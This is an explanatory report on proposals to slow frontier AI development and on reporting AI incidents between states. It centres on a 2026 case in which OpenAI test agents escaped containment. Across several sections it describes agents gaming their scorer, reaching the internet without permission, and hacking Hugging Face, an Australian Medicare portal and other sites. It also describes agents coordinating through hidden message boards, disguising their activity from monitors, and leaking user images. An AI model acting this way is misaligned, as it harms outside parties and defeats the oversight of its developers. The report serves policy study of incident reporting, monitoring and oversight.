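# Slowing frontier AI development and reporting AI incidents between states

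## What a slowdown and an AI incident are, and how the two debates met

Slowing frontier AI development means improving the most capable AI models more slowly than the companies building them could. AI incident reporting means recording when an AI system fails or someone misuses one, and passing the record to somebody who can act on it. For several years, scientists and campaigners debated slowing development in open letters, while officials and database editors worked separately on definitions and forms for incidents. The two debates met in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council. Both had just backed a slower pace, and Altman asked for fast and accurate incident reporting.

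### Frontier models and the worries about them

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as translating a letter or writing software, while a narrow one might only play chess or rank search results. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, uses the term in much this way. A few companies build such models, in stages. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing power ("compute"), a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

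An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can create files, use websites and hand parts of a job to other agents, with little or no human oversight. This makes misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend, more serious than it was in a chatbot. Misalignment can arise when a training objective only approximates what the developer wanted. For example, an agent rewarded for a high score may learn to attack the program that awards the score. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes agents attempting this in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

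Definitions of "loss of control" vary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two side by side. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it more broadly, as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that escaped its test environment for a weekend before engineers noticed and stopped it would fall outside the first definition but arguably within the second.

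Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. If each model does more of the work of building its successor, the successor may arrive sooner and do even more of the work on the model after it. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and that the process could move faster than people can understand and control the results.

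### Five things that "slowing" can mean

People who agree that AI should slow down may want quite different things. The mildest version in common use is a delayed release, in which a company finishes a model but waits to make it public. The delay guards against misuse by outsiders and leaves time to test safeguards. But staff can keep using the model in the meantime, including to build the next one, so a company could postpone a release while speeding up its own research.

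Delaying a training run goes further, because nobody can use the next model until it has been trained. The company postpones pre-training and can move some of its engineers to safety work with the models it already has. Post-training can still improve those models, but a rival that keeps training gains ground.

A limit on the use of AI in AI research would affect recursive self-improvement directly, unlike either delay. For example, a company might restrict how many agents it assigns to research, or temporarily keep its newest model out of that work. Outsiders would find such a limit hard to check because the evidence is in internal logs and working habits.

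A cap on compute is attractive because compute is easier to count. The cap could apply to the FLOP in any one training run, or to the yearly growth in the size of runs. But a fixed cap on training would limit capabilities less and less over time. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, and developers can also improve results by using more compute when a finished model runs, which Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling.

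A halt by treaty would be the most demanding of the five. States would forbid training or research beyond a set level, either for a fixed period or until they agreed that certain conditions had been met. A treaty could bind companies that would never stop voluntarily, but it would need most of the relevant states to join and a way for each to check that the others were complying.

Amodei uses the word "pacing", which he writes "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under pacing, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. "Pause" usually means a halt that its supporters intend to be temporary.

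### Incidents, near misses and who hears of them

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy countries, has the best-known definition of an AI incident. Perset and Aranda (2024) developed it in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, partly by comparing more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. It defines an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses.

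Others define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes both alleged harms and near harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that most of those written for policy are based on harm that has occurred, while broader ones include harm that might have occurred. The EU and California have each written their own legal definition, and New York has adopted California's. The choice of definition affects the debate over slowing AI development. Amodei counts the July incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, though he grants that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so a register that admitted only serious harm might have excluded it.

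It also matters who receives an incident report. A database entry is public and places no obligation on anyone. Members of the public can submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects them from reputable news outlets, so both depend heavily on incidents that are already known. To make records from different countries comparable, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible criteria for describing a case to 29, seven of them mandatory.

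A law can require a company to report an incident to a named regulator within a deadline, and the company can include internal evidence that no journalist would see. Lawmakers can design such a duty in many ways. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes seven choices, including who reports to whom, whether harm must have happened, whether reporters stay anonymous and what follows a report. But the information stays with the regulator unless someone there passes it on.

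Notification between states begins at that point. One government tells others, or an international body, that something has happened, often before anyone knows the full facts. The others can then protect their own systems, and are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. This depends on a company first noticing the event and telling its government. Companies do not always notice incidents reliably. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

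Governments would also have to decide which events to raise with other states. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built an eight-step test for this and applied it to ten cases. The test classed five as needing international coordination, two as deserving an alert and three as needing no international response. It was built to catch near misses but can miss a grave one. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents was rated as deserving an alert, while an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, was screened out. There were only ten cases, and the researchers chose them, so the results don't show how often states would need to talk.

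Gomez and colleagues propose escalating some events before any harm is confirmed. They would do this when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. A company whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have been stolen is in roughly this position, because it knows about the theft but cannot see what the thief does next.

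### The calls of 2023 to 2025

The first call for a pause to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

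The laboratories carried on. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop them, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies. Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but it has less force against the rest of the letter. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute and liability for harm, none of which had to wait for stronger models.

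On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, as did the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not. The statement proposed no measures, which helps to explain how the heads of three competing laboratories could all sign it. They publicly accepted the danger without committing to any particular action.

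The third call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), was for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories in its newsletter and considered them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) names Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among them. Unlike the 2023 letter, which had a threshold and a minimum term, the statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether they had been met.

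The word has since become confusing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the title of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 uses "super intelligence" to mean simply AI.

The companies did not take up the ban. They had tended to argue that governments should regulate quickly but without slowing development (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). That position shifted in September 2026, when Amodei published his case for pacing and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea, though without helping to work out the details.

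### What reporting has to do with slowing

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments have to decide about a new technology before the evidence is strong, and so risk either needless rules or serious harm. They also find that, for most AI risks, systematic data on the frequency and severity of harms are still limited. Incident reports could fill part of that gap, and they could support the case for or against a slowdown.

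Amodei already cites AI incidents as evidence for slowing. He points to the July incident and similar, milder ones at other companies, including Anthropic, and argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage. The reports support only his account of the incidents. His claim about a more capable swarm is a forecast about capabilities, and a critic can accept every report and still reject it. Several years of reports showing only small, quickly contained failures would count against slowing. The number of reports is hard to interpret by itself, however. It may be low because companies detect little or because the rules leave out near misses, and it may be high only because more people use AI. Perset and colleagues expect incidents to rise for that reason alone.

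Companies and states could also use reports as triggers, agreeing in advance that a certain kind of event, once reported, starts a pause. But a company facing a pause has a motive to report late or to describe the event as something else. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules deal with a related problem by requiring investigation of near misses under a no-blame principle. It is hard to see how a system that shuts down a training run could also be free of blame, at least for the company that files the report.

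People can support incident reporting without wanting a slowdown. Someone who thinks a slowdown would forfeit cures or hand the lead to a rival country can still want to know today that agents are attacking other people's servers. The OECD framework lets each country decide how to respond to a report. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting incidents and sharing information about them.

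A slowdown depends on incident reporting more than the reverse. A promise to slow down means little if nobody can tell whether the parties are keeping it, and the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company would both check commitments and report incidents. At the Security Council, Altman asked for rapid systems to report and classify incidents, and Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States rejected international AI controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A duty to notify is much less restrictive than a control on development, so the American position does not by itself rule out such a duty.

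The main events of 2026 came in this order:

- July: delegations from 163 countries attend the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.
- July: a swarm of AI agents attacks targets outside its task in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.
- 26 August: METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, publishes its investigation of the incident.
- Mid-September: Amodei's call for pacing wins the backing of Altman, Musk and Hassabis.
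- 23 September: AI company executives and Bengio brief the UN Security Council.
- 29 September: six US companies sign the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments.
- October: Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI.

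## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and how it was reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full capabilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its products normally use. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

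Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found they could leave notes for each other in a shared internal software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

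Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents went there mainly for clues about the program that would score them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for a way around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI never built such a check, so simply submitting those answers would have worked.

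By the end, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of parts of its systems, and copied four private code repositories and other private data.

### How long each step took

Most of the dates here come from OpenAI's technical report. The date the attack ended comes from Hugging Face's timeline, which is summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July, when the agents were already active on other outside services. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf dated the intrusion itself to 11 July in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), which matches OpenAI's records.

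| Date (2026) | Event | Days since previous dated step | Days from break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of this at around the same time | – | −46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd network activity; staff let the test continue | 32 | −14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken over the software store, and takes it offline | 8 | −6 |
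| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | 2 | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | 4 | 0 |
| 13 July | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts their access | 2 | 2 |
| By 16 July, exact date not given | Hugging Face tells law enforcement | – | 5 at most |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | 3 | 5 |
| 19 July | A second alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests | 3 | 8 |
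| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | 1 | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 1 | 10 |
| Date not given | OpenAI tells any government | – | – |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last running version it has found of the research model's family | 8 | 18 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 28 | 46 |

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack but responded fairly quickly once it had. Its staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. But during those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security tools. The notice came too late to help with containment, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week earlier.

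The alert of 19 July came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the events that led to the break-in. Without it, OpenAI might have taken even longer to learn that it was the source of the break-in.

An earlier and longer delay was the 22 days between the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. On 27 June responders traced the odd activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages even after 5 July. A duty to notify outsiders of harm would not have applied at that stage, because OpenAI did not yet know of any harm to outsiders. If the duty had also covered near misses, OpenAI might have had to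 consider whether to report the messages on 5 July, six days before the break-in.

For a few days, each company also knew only part of what had happened. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it got in touch again about some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. The companies found the match by comparing technical details, which neither could have done alone. They might have found it earlier if they had had a shared place for such comparisons, but only if OpenAI had already been looking.

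Governments barely appear in the record. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, and a source told Reuters that this meant the FBI. OpenAI's July posts and its table of key events give no date on which it informed a government. The only official notice that can be roughly dated therefore came from Hugging Face, which did not know at the time who the attacker was. By 23 August the state of Alabama had opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

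### What the first accounts left out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, correctly reported that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but it was wrong about where they came from. The company supposed that somebody had either tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or used an unrestricted open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Either would have meant that a hostile person was behind the agents, so for at least four days the company and the police had reason to treat an accident as a deliberate attack. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters that he saw no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A government that found unknown agents in its own systems might have reacted with more alarm during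 those four days.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published its account, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. OpenAI's later updates and METR's investigation substantially changed what was known about the incident.

| Subject | OpenAI on 21 July | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | No number of agents | About 700 agents in the attack |
| Coordination | No mention | A message board with about 1,200 users |
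| Aim | To get test solutions from Hugging Face's database | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Earlier warnings | No mention | Signs in May, the alert of 27 June and the takeover found on 5 July |
| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | It did so six days after the attack had ended |
| Other services | No mention | Agents used four accounts on four other services |
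| The stronger model | A "pre-release" model | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |

OpenAI called these findings preliminary, and under staged reporting a first notice is allowed to contain mistakes. The mistake about the agents' aim is excusable on those grounds, since METR revised that account only after working through about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's failure to mention earlier warnings is harder to excuse, because it had opened a security incident over the takeover of its software store 16 days before it published the post. Staff may not yet have connected the two events, but both involved the same evaluation and the same piece of software. A reporting form with a question about related earlier events would have prompted staff to look for a connection.

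Corrections followed in stages. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed the use of accounts on other services. The same day, the chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud computing company, confirmed that agents had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two more incidents, at outside firms that test its models, in which activity had again gone beyond the intended limits. OpenAI executives spoke at the Black Hat security conference the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported from the talk that agents had been leaving each other messages for months.

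METR's investigation provides the best evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of what OpenAI knew. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

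Several people thought these terms too narrow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who argues that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access and so have to limit their scrutiny. METR partly concedes this, writing that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Embedded evaluators with a standing right of access would be less exposed to this pressure, depending on who could remove them.

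The dates on which OpenAI's staff saw and dismissed warnings therefore come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Anonymous sources gave Reuters a compatible story in July, including notes that agents had left in OpenAI's systems before the escape. OpenAI replied that the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

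### The cases that came out in September

The technical report of 26 August called the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. A similar case became public within two weeks. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German site about programming, as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, swapping tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent then pointed the others to a backup page.

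OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it in September. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the EU's legal deadline.

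Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints OpenAI's explanation in full. The company said it had treated misalignment largely as a research matter, to be written up in publications about its models. It handled the Hugging Face case differently because that case had caused a security breach, which triggered an established procedure. The agents behaved similarly in the two cases, so the way each event was classified did much to determine whether outsiders heard about it within days.

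Independent researchers soon found that the agents had reached at least a dozen other sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). On the same day, 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that the agents' campaign to evade monitoring was more sprawling than OpenAI had disclosed. He also objected to the limits on independent auditing.

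The Australian case bears most directly on reporting between states. An OpenAI agent asked for information, was refused, and found another way into the systems behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive".

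OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September by emailing a government department's generic address. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which makes the delay 54 days. Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, dates it to June, which makes the delay at least 72 days. Neither article gives the date OpenAI discovered the breach, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting.

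Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after the company emailed a general inbox in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September in New York (already the 24th in Australia), after a telephone call with Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. An Australian inquiry will consider criminal charges against OpenAI and why the country's own security agencies missed the intrusion. ABC News describes no role for the US government in passing on the warning.

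Two days later OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that hosting companies had removed most but not all of the images. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The August report had said that the Hugging Face activity did not affect customer data. That statement may still be true, but few readers would have guessed from it that other agents had been leaking users' images.

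By then OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents might have affected them. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that agents had read data from the US Census Bureau and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had paused training and expected its review to take months. It still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had found. But Mills writes that OpenAI had first seen the attack mainly as a security breach, and now regarded it as part of a broader pattern of models using misaligned strategies on difficult tasks.

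### Incidents at Anthropic and other companies

Other developers had smaller cases. In the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder, citing METR, says Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, much as OpenAI's did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions an Anthropic case from a few months earlier in which a model was exploring a misconfigured machine.

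These disclosures are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because each company decides how hard to look for incidents and how much to publish. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers. OpenAI's list grew so long partly because journalists, independent researchers and legislators spent two months looking for more incidents, and Anthropic hasn't faced a search on that scale. METR has asked all the companies to log such events systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation of what drove the agents' behaviour.

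### How serious the incident was

The direct harm was small. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers rely on. The Australian government has since published the information the agent took. The clearest harm to individuals was the leak of 53 images.

Some of the investigators' findings support Amodei's warning that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage. The agents worked together to reach goals that none could have reached alone, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent successfully disguised what it was doing, though only on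 a small scale.

The most worrying evidence comes from OpenAI's later review of one of the training runs that produced the research model. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. In some cases, training had rewarded the agents for succeeding this way. If that holds elsewhere, more training could make the problem worse. However, the finding comes from one run at one company, and it does not show how much damage a stronger group of agents could do against defenders who were expecting an attack.

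Others see an ordinary failure by a careless company. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that describing the agents as acting on their own deflects blame from OpenAI, because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them allowed. OpenAI's own experiments give this view some support. When the company repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they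 suggest that existing precautions would have stopped much of the attack.

The claim that the damage was small has held up better than the claim that the failure belonged to one company. The wiki, the Australian portal and the cases at Anthropic and Meta show similar behaviour in several settings and at several developers. Cools's point about human decisions still holds, since people at each of those companies chose how to run their tests. The remaining dispute is whether better containment is enough. If isolation and monitoring can keep up with each new model, companies can fix the problem without slowing development. Amodei's case for pacing depends on these safeguards falling behind. Between May and July, OpenAI staff saw the warnings and restarted the tests, which is evidence for his case.

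## Slowing without stopping: Anthropic's proposal and its own delay

Employees of the frontier companies asked for a way to slow AI down before their chief executives did. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter soon had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

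The signatories think that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. But they don't ask anybody to slow down yet. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he wanted slower progress now, beginning with what a company could do by itself.

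### What the extra time would be for

Amodei makes a forecast that connects his two reasons for slowing down, recursive self-improvement and the July incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would be a vastly larger attack than the one in July, when agents got into 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Whether it happens depends on how fast capabilities grow and how well defenders use AI.

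He thinks researchers could use extra time well now, though they could not have in 2023, because today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. If slowing down gave companies an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and the companies spent that time on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants to use the technology.

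Amodei's plan may not be able to slow development by a year or two. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, since otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his essay of 30 November, he puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. American companies could therefore use up their whole lead and still fall short of two years, unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips held it back.

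The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, he argues that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years. If he is right, a slowdown confined to democracies cannot make the risk very small, and an agreement with China would be necessary. His group would rather pause AI research altogether while seeking that agreement.

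### Three steps, one of them binding

The September plan has three steps, though Amodei does not insist on their order. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their offices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

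For the last step he describes several levels of agreement, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. It would be harder to get rival powers to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". But a speed limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because satellites can photograph missile silos, while the evidence of how a company uses AI in its own research is mostly in its internal records.

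Only the commitment to embedded evaluators was binding in September, and it applied only to Anthropic. The company made it voluntarily and would face no legal penalty for abandoning it.

Rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote in the evening that the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed working through. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

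Posts like these require little of the people who write them, but Altman went further than the others. He promised that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators and told employees that the company was considering slower development, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. He also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because there was too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favoured the companies asking for them.

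OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models that month. It did so after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The delay is therefore a poor test of pacing, which means companies slowing down before something goes wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

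An embedded evaluator would have an office, an access badge and a company laptop. Amodei wants the evaluator to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models, looking at the training process as well as the finished model. He considers embedding evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

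The limits on METR's investigation of the July incident show why standing access could matter. Someone with an employee's access might have seen the 27 June alert and asked why the test was still running.

Anthropic described its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights. Johnson (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

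OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The agreed scope could limit what the groups are able to examine. METR was also free to publish its July investigation, but it could not examine what OpenAI's managers had done.

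Neither agreement requires anyone to tell a government anything. An evaluator who finds an incident can publish a report of it, subject to redaction, which a regulator in another country can then read. This is slower than a notification, and it happens only if the evaluator thinks the incident is worth publishing.

### The outline of a law

By late November Amodei wanted a federal law that would impose these practices on every company at or near the frontier. He organises the proposal around five principles. The table lists each one beside the nearest step Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

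| Principle | What the law would require | Nearest voluntary step by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | Limited internal use of one frontier model while testing continued |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or outsiders they license; power for the government to block releases, training and internal use | General release of new frontier models paused until misuse filters improve |
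| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at all frontier companies | Access for METR and others |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before a much more capable model can help improve its successors | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
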